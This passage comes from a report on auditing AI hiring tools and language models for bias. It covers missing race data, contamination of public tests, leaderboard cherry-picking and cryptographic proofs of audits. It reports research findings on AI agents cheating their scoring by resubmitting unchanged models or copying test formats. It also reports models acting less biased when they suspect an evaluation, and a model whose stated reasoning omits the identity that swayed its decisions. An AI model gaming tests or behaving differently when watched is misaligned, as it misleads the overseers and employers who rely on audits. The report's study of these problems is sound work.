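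### Missing data on race and sex

Auditors cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to each one, and many applicants do not state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, this information was missing for some applicants. In several audits, it was missing for more people than the audit included.

To see how much the gaps could hide, the researchers worked out the highest and lowest possible selection rates for each group. If *x* people have no recorded race, the extremes for a group are

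lowest rate = selected / (applicants + *x*)

highest rate = (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*)

HackerRank's audit leaves out 1,053 candidates of unknown race. It includes 1,070 Black candidates, and the system cleared about 815 of them. If all the missing candidates were Black and the system flagged every one, the clearance rate for Black candidates would drop to 815 / 2,123, or 38%. Dividing that by the 86% rate for Hispanic candidates gives an impact ratio of 0.45. If they were all Black and the system cleared every one, the ratio would be 1.02.

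Neither extreme is likely. Across all the audits with enough information for the calculation, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that applicants of unknown race had the same racial mix as the others, the share fell to 28%. That assumption is more sensible, though people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who state it.

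They suggest a simple improvement: publishing the selection rate for applicants whose race is unknown. Suppose HackerRank had reported that its system flagged 20% of these applicants, or about 211 people. Then at most 211 extra Black candidates could have been flagged, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.45 to 0.74. The company could publish the selection rate without learning or revealing anybody's race.

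Very small groups are missing from the audits for another reason. The rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on three people is unreliable. In Wright and colleagues' sample, auditors left out 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. The omission is statistically reasonable, but it means an Indigenous applicant will usually find nothing about her group in the audit. Pooling would help here, provided the auditor also published each employer's own figures.

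### Guessing race from names

HackerRank had no record of its candidates' race or sex, so it guessed both from their names. It said that its contracts with customers restricted what it could do with the data, and that it chose open-source software to make the guesses so that it would not have to send names to another company. BABL AI cautioned readers to interpret the results with these limits in mind.

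Wrong guesses tend to make a gap look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 40% of one group and 28% of another group of equal size, for a ratio of 0.70. If the software puts a quarter of each group in the other one by mistake, and its mistakes have nothing to do with who gets selected, the measured rates become

0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 28% = 37%

0.75 × 28% + 0.25 × 40% = 31%

The measured ratio is 0.84, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. An auditor who knew how often the software guessed wrong could correct for this. BABL AI's criteria require companies to account for such errors in the ratios, and BABL AI marked HackerRank as having met them, but the posted ratios have no margins of error.

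### Privacy and the publication of records

ProPublica could publish its data because Florida treats arrest and court records as public. But anyone who downloads the file can see personal information about thousands of people, many of whom did not reoffend. The retailer has no comparable right to publish its applicants' work histories, scores and race. Removing the names would not protect applicants enough, since former colleagues could often recognise an applicant from her list of jobs.

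Employers could release much more than they do now without publishing anything about individuals. For each job, they could publish the number of applicants, the number selected, the cutoff they used, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. Readers could then see the pooling in the example of employers X and Y and recompute every ratio. For small employers, some of these counts would be low enough to identify people, and those would have to stay private or go only to the regulator.

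Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to file every audit with the regulator in a format that software can read, and want the regulator to keep all the audits on one public site. An employer can currently replace last year's audit with this year's at the same web address. The researchers saw this happen repeatedly, and found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports they had from 2023. For those 13, they often could not tell whether a ratio had changed because the employer changed its tool or because the auditor used different data.

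## What a clean published result can miss

Suppose the provider of the retailer's model publishes a paired test that found no gap between women and men, along with every application, every score and the counts for McNemar's test. Outsiders rerun the test and get the same result. The retailer's tool could still be biased against applicants the test did not cover, or when given instructions the test did not use. The provider could also have tested twenty versions of the model and published only the best result.

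### Groups and situations nobody tested

Local Law 144 requires impact ratios by sex and race, so an employer can comply without anyone checking how its tool treats older or disabled applicants. Academic tests have similar gaps. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) compared Black with White job candidates and women with men, but did not examine age, disability, pregnancy, non-binary gender or other ethnic groups. The paper cites research that found language models biased against candidates with disabilities, so at least one of these omissions matters.

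Bias against a combination of traits can stay hidden, like the low shortlisting rate for women over 50 in the earlier example. It can even cancel out so that neither trait shows a gap on its own. Suppose the retailer's model receives equal numbers of equally qualified applicants from four groups and selects the following shares of each group.

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 40% | 35% |
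| White | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Both | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Comparing women with men shows no gap, and neither does comparing Black with White applicants. But a Black woman's chance of an interview is ten percentage points lower than a White woman's or a Black man's. Reporting results for every combination of race and gender would reveal this, and Gaebler and colleagues could do so with their eight versions of each application. This takes more data, since eight groups need about four times as many applications as two for the same precision in each group.

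Tests can also easily leave out languages and long conversations. Anthropic's political test covers American politics and grades one reply to each prompt. A model could pass it and still drift towards a user's politics over an hour of conversation, or treat the two sides less evenly in Spanish. The retailer knows which languages its applicants write in and can ask for tests in those.

### The form of the questions

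Many political questionnaires ask a model to agree or disagree with a list of statements. A model that would normally set out both sides has to pick one, so the questionnaire may show a lean that users rarely see. Röttger and others showed in 2024 that models answered the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire, differently when they had to choose an option than when they could reply freely. Rewording the statements also changed the answers.

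Tests that use open-ended questions can also miss political bias. If a model always gave arguments from both sides and then recommended the left-wing policy, a tester who checked only whether both sides appeared would call it balanced.

Small restrictions on the answer can affect a test's result as much as the question does. A critic reran the Washington Post's test of GPT-5.5 with the same instructions, and the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was close to the Post's 80%. The share was 62% without the 30-word limit and 34% without any of the instructions. The Post's figure describes very short answers, which few people ask for.

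No form of test can settle whether a model is biased, because testers also have to decide what counts as neutral. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) points out that an opinion halfway between left and right is itself a political position. Testers can still run several forms of test and report each result separately. If the results differ, the one from the test closest to how people use the model should count most.

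### Realistic details that bring out bias

Karvonen and Marks started from tests on which language models had already done well. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In this simple test, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of about two percentage points or less.

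The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from the company's careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the study was 12 points when averaged over the four anti-discrimination instructions, and it reached 15 with some individual instructions.

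Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men, and the gaps by sex were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but deleting it made little difference. They also saw gaps in the same direction with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

Nobody could easily have predicted which prompts would produce bias. When the commercial models had to write brief reasoning before answering, the gap caused by Meta's description disappeared. It came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so reading it would not have revealed the bias, much as in the loan test described earlier.

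Taking names off the applications did not solve the problem either. The researchers tested anonymous résumés that differed only in which college's alumni network they mentioned. The open models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory.

The researchers' figures for how many candidates each open model accepted suggest one reason the simple test found so little. The last column shows the results after they altered the models' internal activity to remove the bias.

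| Model | Accepted, simple test | Accepted, realistic test | Realistic test, after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 95.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.8% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.9% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.6% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

A model that accepts 95% of candidates makes few rejections that could fall unevenly across groups. The realistic prompts made the models accept fewer candidates, so more were near the cutoff, where a small preference can change the decision. The retailer selects one applicant in five, so a test in which nearly everyone passes would be a poor way to judge its tool for bias.

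To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and sex in each model's activations, much as in the steering experiments described earlier. As the model processed an application, they moved its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups, at every layer and every word. This cut the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all.

The directions came from invented scenarios but also worked on real résumés, and on the anonymous ones that named a college. This is good evidence that the models had been responding to race, and that this response takes a similar form inside the model in different settings. General ability fell only slightly, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropping by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

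Besides closing the gap, the alteration raised Gemma 3 12B's overall acceptance rate in the realistic test by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But if a model favours one group by 12 points, raising the other group to the same level lifts the overall rate by only 6. The rest of the increase must be a side effect, and an employer would want to know which extra candidates the model was accepting.

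Only someone with access to the model's weights can make this change, so the retailer could not apply it to a commercial model. But the retailer can test the model with its own job advertisement, instructions and selection rate. Even Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts mostly lacked a detailed job description.

### Publishing the best of many results

Every test score is partly luck, and the highest of many scores usually reflects more luck than a typical one. Suppose a provider has 20 versions of a hiring tool, all with a true impact ratio of 0.78, and tests each on a different sample with a typical error of 0.05. The results will average about 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. But the highest of the 20 will, on average, be about 1.87 times the typical error above the mean, or about 0.87, which passes. If the provider publishes that result, an outsider who checks it will get the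 same figure, as with the twenty wordings described earlier. Only a test on new applicants is likely to give a figure nearer 0.78.

The best-documented case concerns the general quality of chatbots. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that shows people two anonymous answers, asks which is better and turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested several private versions at once and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 private versions there in the month before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and also submits models to the leaderboard.

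They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much scores could differ by chance alone. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that two scores can easily differ by 17 points when each has a margin of error of about 20. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer can gain several places with the same model by keeping the higher of two such scores.

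The operators are more persuasive about the size of the effect. LMArena estimates that testing 50 versions would add about 11 points to a score based on 3,000 votes, and that the gain fades as people vote on the released model. Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It also argues that any developer may test several versions, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena promised to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived.

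The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the leaderboard operators' first reply did not address cherry-picking. He argues that letting developers discard low scores without publishing them encourages them to game the leaderboard and hides useful information about how well they are doing. His concern is especially relevant to published bias tests, because they usually have a fixed set of answers, so a lucky result is not gradually corrected by new votes as it would be on a leaderboard.

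Outsiders cannot see the discarded versions, but they can estimate how many would be enough to undermine a result. Yang and Chen (2026) did this for a different leaderboard in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* The number depends on how similar the versions are, because near-copies get similar scores, so picking the best of them benefits less from luck. In their examples, trying 27 related versions was equivalent to trying 5 to 19 unrelated ones. One model's lead lost its statistical support if the developer had tried as few as three versions, while another model's lead kept its support under every correction they report. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models, 391 were too small to distinguish from chance even without any hidden versions.

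The same reasoning applies to a published impact ratio. With equally large samples, it takes much less hidden selection to explain a ratio of 0.81 than one of 0.95.

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) warn in *OATH* that a dishonest provider can make a published sample or an audited version look fairer than the system in use.

### Registering the test in advance

A tester can limit her freedom to pick results by publishing a dated plan before running the test. The plan should name the model, the instructions, the groups, the number of pairs and the largest gap she will tolerate. Readers can then check whether she changed any of these after seeing the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, includes an item on whether a test's designers published such a plan before building the test.

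*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also recommends that testers disclose how many wordings they tried before registering, which models they tried them on, and whether early results influenced their final hypotheses. A tester may have good reasons for trying fifteen wordings and registering only one, but readers should know about the other fourteen. If a language model grades the answers, the plan should also specify the model's version and instructions.

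Researchers who already know how current models behave can still write a plan that favors the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses this by having researchers register a test for models that do not yet exist. The team first ran 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their protocol and the rules for which future models would qualify. They ran the main test on Grok 4.20, the first model to qualify, and used five later models to check whether the result persisted.

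This works well for outsiders, who get a new model when it is released. It restrains a provider much less, because the provider may have been running its next model internally for months.

Registration costs little money. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that researchers generally recommend it, although it can make projects longer and more stressful. It also reports that AI research venues did not require registration. The main weakness of registration is that nobody can tell from a registered plan whether the provider had already run the same test privately. A provider could also register ten tests and publicise one. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. A public register of bias tests would need a similar rule.

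### Fixing the model before the auditor draws the sample

The provider can still change the model after a test plan is registered, and often supplies the test applications too. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that addresses both problems. For the retailer's model, it would have three steps.

1. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model, which is a short code computed from the weights and a random number. The code does not reveal the weights, but the provider cannot feasibly find another model that matches it.
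2. The auditor draws a new random sample of applications and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider runs the model on the sample and proves that the result came from the committed model.

The provider must fix the model before seeing the applications, because it could otherwise tailor the model to them. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes for proving properties of secret models and judged six at least partly vulnerable.

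They also calculate how large a sample the auditor needs to check accuracy. Suppose she wants an error rate of at most 10% and passes any model that errs on no more than 12% of 10,000 cases. The chance of failing a model whose true error rate is 10% or less, or of passing one whose rate is above 14%, is below one in 1,000. Narrowing that four-point gap to two points takes 40,000 cases.

Comparing women with men takes more applications because the auditor has to measure two rates. By the same formula, she would need about 40,000 applications from each sex to be nearly certain of the gap to within two points. This cautious estimate holds whatever the selection rates are. A paired test can use far fewer applications because each one serves as its own control.

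An auditor who draws her own sample can still draw it from the wrong pool. If she samples IT résumés when the retailer is hiring store managers, her result will be of little use, even if she reports it honestly. The retailer has the relevant applications, so it would have to give her access to them.

### Proving that the result came from that model

In the third step, most providers would refuse to give the auditor the weights so that she could rerun the model herself. A zero-knowledge proof lets her check the result without seeing the weights. The provider rewrites the model's calculation as a very long list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers. The auditor then sends random numbers as challenges, and the provider must send back values that fit the whole calculation.

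In one common method, sumcheck, each challenge halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A provider that altered any part of the sum would almost certainly fail the check. Further cryptography hides the weights, so the auditor learns only that the result is correct.

Making a proof takes much longer than checking one. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) through a model with 13 billion parameters takes nearly 15 minutes on one graphics processor. One pass is enough for a yes-or-no answer to a long application. A paired test with 1,000 pairs needs 2,000 passes, which would take about 500 hours, or three weeks, on one processor. A provider with 100 processors could finish in five hours. So for models of this size, a yearly audit looks practical,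 but proving every answer as customers receive it does not.

These proofs are getting faster, and the time they take depends on what the provider proves. Xia and colleagues list one system that handles a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second, a figure from its vendor's blog. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies how well a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters performs on text the auditor chooses. That takes 41 to 59 seconds, plus two or three minutes to commit to the weights.

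*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 388 seconds, with a method that takes milliseconds. Each check in the faster method covers only a sample of the calculation, one path of values through the network. Its proof is also larger, about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes.

Some researchers have built proofs of fairness, but for models much smaller than large language models. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses no test cases, because a model that is fair on one dataset may not be fair on another. It uses the model's weights and summary statistics about each group to calculate a limit on how far the groups' selection rates can differ, then proves that the calculation is correct. This took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters, about 150 times smaller than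 a 7-billion-parameter language model. The guarantee covers any applicants who fit the statistics, but it applies only to yes-or-no classifiers and to two groups at a time.

Franzese and colleagues extend the proof to the model that customers use. The provider proves that its model is fair on a set of test data and then answers customers' queries, while the auditor receives a commitment to each query. The provider later proves that the answers to a random sample of these queries came from the same model, and that the model was fair across the real queries. Zhang and colleagues report that this approach needs about 7,600 proofs instead of the million that a full check would need. It adds about a quarter of a second to each query, and the later audit takes about 10 seconds per query for a model with 42.5 million parameters. It also requires a record of each person's race or sex, which many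 employers do not have.

Secure hardware is an alternative to these proofs. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which the provider loads an encrypted model, and the auditor an encrypted test, into a sealed part of a computer that neither can look into. The computer runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to that model and that test. In a trial with a small Llama model, this cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar computer without the seal and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer secure graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about five times the ordinary cost. Everyone has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon.

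Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the sealed area, and the compressed version's accuracy on MMLU was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the full version. They suggest that a provider could audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed record that the first was made from the second. This seems risky for bias audits, because compression that affects so many answers could also change how the model treats different groups. Zero-knowledge proofs have a milder version of this problem, because current systems round the model's numbers before proving anything about them.

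A proof also covers only what the provider committed to. If the commitment contains the weights but not the instructions, the retailer can add Meta-style paragraphs about company culture and get a gap that the audited system did not have. And a provider could commit to 27 models, have them all audited and publish only the proof for the best one, unless the auditor must publish every commitment and result.

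None of these methods makes a weak test stronger. A perfect proof attached to Karvonen and Marks's simple test would have confirmed that Mistral Small's gap was 2 points, but the gap could still have been 11 points once an employer added its own company description.

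## What publishing the test questions costs

Outsiders have to read a test's questions to know whether a clean result came from a demanding test. Critics of Anthropic's political test could object to particular prompts only because Anthropic had published them all. But publishing the questions may make a test less reliable for later models, because text on the public web can end up in their training data and a developer who has the questions can train a model to do well on them.

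### How a model can learn a public test

Developers take much of their training text from the web. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people copy new tests into code repositories, forums and other datasets, until developers can no longer reliably filter them out. A model trained on that text may learn the questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen by accident.

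A developer can also train towards the test on purpose without putting its questions in the training data, for instance by writing similar examples or by tuning the model to give the kind of answer the grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing", and uses "benchleaking" for cases where the questions do enter the training data.

How much either helps depends on the test. BBQ is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about social bias. A question might describe two people from different groups and ask which of them is bad at maths. If the description doesn't give enough information, the right answer is "can't tell". A model could memorise the answers, or learn to pick "can't tell" whenever a question contrasts two groups, and still mark down women's job applications. Anthropic's political prompts have no answer key, so a model gains little from having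 seen them. But Anthropic also published its grader's instructions, and a developer could train a model on essays written to satisfy those instructions.

Training a model towards tests can make it fairer if the developer uses several different tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise ways to train small open models out of ten faults, including letting a person's demographic group influence an answer. The agents knew which three to five tests would score their work but never saw the questions. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a further test the researchers had kept from the agents. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over.

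Chen and colleagues classed 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, and in ten it copied a test's format into the training data. None of these ten reached the top three for its fault.

### How much contamination changes scores

The most convincing way to detect contamination is to get a model to reproduce the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) a few solved questions and one unsolved one, and let them keep writing. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them.

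The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, counting every question it had recited as wrong.

| Base model | Average score | With recited questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first place to last. It is crude, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions without having seen them, and a model may also have memorized questions that it did not recite. But the gap between ERNIE and DeepSeek shows that contamination differs greatly between models of the same period, so subtracting a fixed number of points from every score would not correct for it.

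Grading rules can leak too. The same researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for writing four-part harmony in the style of Bach, one of the test tasks. Its answer included the pitch range of each voice, which the grading software checks but the instructions do not mention. Hidden rules of this kind also appeared in its ordinary attempts at 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

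Even proof that a model was trained on a question does not show how much this raised its score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from the task. One copy of a model was trained on the facts for half the tasks and a second copy on the facts for the other half, so exactly one copy had been trained on the fact for any given task.

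Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from the 25% that guessing would give. Rewording the tasks left the gain almost the same, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. Changing the names and structure of the underlying data still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. A tester therefore can't make a public question new again by paraphrasing it. But the training repeated each fact dozens of times, so a question that appears once on the web may have much less effect.

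All of this evidence comes from tests of ability, and there is much less on bias tests. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) checked four sets of bias questions, including BBQ, with a method called Min-K% Prob, which looks at the words in a passage that the model gave the lowest probability. New text usually contains some very unlikely words, so if even the least likely ones have fairly high probabilities, the model has probably seen the passage before. The check found no sign of this for any question in the four sets. The paper notes that no single method can rule out contamination, and later stages of training can hide the traces these methods look for.

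*Lost in Translation* (2026), which compares ten models' bias scores in English and other languages, offers a weaker check. It reports results separately for 125 public BBQ questions and 37 newly written ones. Bias scores in other languages averaged 0.011 lower than in English on the BBQ questions and 0.026 lower on the new ones, and both margins of error included zero. The two differences were similar, but 37 new questions are too few to reveal a modest effect.

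Contamination has clearly inflated some scores in programming and general knowledge, but nobody seems to have shown that it has inflated scores on a bias test. This gives some reassurance about past scores, but not much about a test that a developer has a commercial reason to pass.

### What a rising score can mean

If a model's score rises after the questions are published, as Claude's did on Anthropic's political test, the model may have become fairer, or it may have memorised answers or learned the form of the test. An outsider can tell these explanations apart with two more tests, one using new questions of the same form and one measuring the same bias in a different way.

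| Why the score rose | On new questions of the same form | On a different test of the same bias |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised answers | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| The model learned the form of the test | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| The model became fairer | Gain remains | Gain remains |

In practice a model may do a little of all three, and the gain will shrink without disappearing.

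*CoEval* (2026) demonstrates the first comparison. It trained a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100% on them, while the much more capable GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%, so the new questions ranked the two models correctly.

A lower score on new questions does not prove contamination, because the new questions may be harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of programming tasks but only 68.0% after small changes to them. Without a model to compare against that had never seen the originals, nobody can tell how much of that drop came from familiarity. New questions can also be easier. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models averaged 68.3% on the public questions and 72.0% on the secret ones.

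The remedy is to run an older model, trained before the questions came out, on both sets. The figures below are invented.

| | Public questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained before release | 94% | 92% |
| Current model | 99% | 93% |
| Gain | 5 points | 1 point |

The older model's scores show that the new questions are about two points harder. The current model gained five points on the public questions but only one on the new ones, so about four points came from something specific to the public questions. If each set had 1,350 independent pairs, the margin of error on that four-point figure would be about 2.4 points. A test with only 36 new pairs, like The Stochastic Parrot's, could not detect a four-point difference. The method also requires the provider to keep the older model available.

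Where no older model exists, researchers can use other models for comparison. *Silencer* (2025) used ConStat, which predicts a model's score on a public test from how it and other models do on newly generated tests. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored significantly higher than predicted on language understanding. Contamination is the most likely explanation, though these models might simply do better on questions written by people.

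Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, which can affect measured bias. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) write in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often say they recognise an evaluation. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies how models' own values influence their answers. In one of its tasks, telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias. Without that note, most showed little sign of suspecting a test. Models are presumably more likely to suspect one when the question is public and well known.

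### Sealed questions: how NIST tests face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes detailed results from tests that the public cannot see. Developers send NIST their face recognition software, and NIST runs it on a collection of photographs that it does not release. NIST tests iris recognition in the same way, on what it calls "sequestered test data".

The face tests run continuously, but NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) allows each developer only one submission every four months in each main track. This limit protects the test, because a developer who could submit a new version every day could use the scores to tune the software to the secret photographs, or keep submitting until one version got a lucky result.

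In a one-to-one test, the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In a one-to-many test, it searches a collection of photographs for a match, as the police might. It can err either by matching two different people (a false match) or by failing to match two photographs of the same person (a false non-match).

To compare false matches across groups, NIST sets each program's threshold so that it wrongly matches about 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people overall. According to its *FRTE Demographics*, NIST then measures the rate separately for each combination of five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, 50 groups in all. Both people in a pair come from the same group, because confusion is most likely there. NIST names every program and publishes its lowest and highest group rates and the ratio between them.

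That ratio can fall even when no group is better off. If the worst group has a rate of 100 in a million and the best group has a rate of 1 in a million, the ratio is 100. If the best group's rate doubles to 2 in a million, the ratio falls to 50. NIST also divides the worst rate by the average over all groups, a measure that is less sensitive to one very low rate.

In December 2019 NIST reported how the accuracy of nearly 200 face recognition programs varied by sex, age, and race or country of birth. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. With good photographs, these rates were generally highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Some programs from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the gap depends on how developers build the software. Women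 had more false matches than men. False non-match rates varied much less, usually by less than a factor of three.

NIST thinks false matches may be more common in groups that rarely appear in the training photographs. It attributes many false non-matches to poor photographs, such as badly lit portraits of dark-skinned people or pictures of very tall people taken without adjusting the camera.

The tests were still running in 2026. By March the one-to-one test included more than 350 programs, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. In August it reported that the leading one-to-many programs were getting closer in accuracy (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*).

 

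In September, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that differences between demographic groups persisted even as the ranking of one-to-one programs changed. In October, NIST began requiring newcomers to the one-to-many test to meet a minimum one-to-one accuracy (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

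The public has to trust that NIST's photographs suit the purpose, that their labels are right and that no developer has seen them. It also has to trust developers to sell the same software they submitted. NIST is fairly easy to trust because it has no face recognition product to sell and publishes unflattering results about named companies. But nobody else can run the test with the same photographs, so no outsider could take over when NIST paused its face and iris tests in 2025 for a system upgrade (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*).

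Sealed tests are harder to use for language models than for face recognition, for two reasons. The first is that whether two political prompts are fair mirror images is a matter of judgement, and a reader who cannot see them has to accept the tester's. Readers of NIST's results don't need to see the photographs, because whether two of them show the same person is a matter of fact. The second is that most commercial language models run only on the provider's computers, whereas developers hand their face recognition software to NIST. A tester therefore has to send the secret questions to the provider, which could keep them. *M-GATE* (2026), a language test with private questions and a public leaderboard, lists possible remedies that include encryption and promises from providers not to train on the questions. The sealed hardware described earlier would give stronger protection than a promise.

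### Publishing some of the questions

A tester can publish a sample of the questions and keep the rest secret. *AusClinBench* has 30 public questions and 112 secret ones. Readers can see what the questions are like, and the tester can watch for contamination by comparing scores on the two sets. So far, only 7 of 28 models do better on the public questions. If most later models did, that would suggest contamination.

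According to *AusClinBench*, though, such a comparison cannot show whether a model has seen the questions. A proper check would require either a canary string or a public hash of the secret questions. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that the tester puts in the file with the questions. If a model can complete it, the file was probably in its training data. A hash works like the commitment to a model's weights described earlier, and lets the tester prove later that the questions have not changed.

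Readers have to trust that the secret questions resemble the public ones. The tester can give them more reason to do so by choosing the public questions at random. OpenAI evidently did not do this when it published ten prompts on just two of its 100 topics. Even if a reader finds nothing wrong with 30 randomly chosen questions, up to about 10% of the others could still be faulty.

Readers also depend on the tester to disclose changes. *AusClinBench* set a pass mark of 90% before running any model, raised it to 95% after seeing results, and disclosed the change.

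### Writing new questions for each round

A tester can publish the template for the questions and generate new ones each time. This works well for hiring tests. Gaebler and colleagues' 801 applications, eight groups and 20 names per group allow 128,160 different versions, and a tester could add new applications every year. For less structured tests, a language model can write the questions. *CoEval* generated 400 and found that none shared a run of 13 words with any of 491 questions from five public tests. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) also generates realistic questions likely to bring out bias, and offers a set that people have checked.

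New questions prevent a model from reciting answers, but a developer can still train on thousands of examples from the same template. If the template varies only the names, a model could learn to ignore names but still penalise employment gaps. The tester should therefore also change the template from time to time.

The public has to trust that each round is equally hard. A model's score could rise from 94% to 97% just because the new political prompts are milder. Running some older models on each new set would show whether it is easier. The tester can publish the questions once a round is over, so outsiders have to trust their quality only until then.

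### Publishing the questions when the test retires

Some testers keep their questions and answers secret until they have finished using them. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) compared twenty models from ten providers, using questions and answers whose author had kept them off the public web. The researchers also compared models whose training data ended at different dates, since a leak would mostly help the newer ones.

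Until the tester releases the questions, the public has to trust the tester about everything, including whether the questions are good. Afterwards, outsiders can read them, regrade the answers and rerun the test on models trained before the release, which cannot have learned the questions from it. If the tester published a hash of the questions at the start, outsiders can also confirm that the released questions are the ones the models answered.

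For bias tests, this seems the best compromise when combined with new questions each year, because every result can eventually be checked and no developer can train on the current questions. But with the delay, an error like Anthropic's mistaken 28% could take two years to come to light. Employers would have relied on it in the meantime, and the provider might have withdrawn the model that outsiders needed to repeat the test.

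## How model updates make an audit go out of date

A bias audit describes a model on the day somebody tested it. An employer in New York can rely on one for a year under Local Law 144, and during that year the provider may change, replace or withdraw the model. The best evidence so far suggests that a large bias often keeps its direction through such changes, but that its size and form vary.

### What can change after an audit

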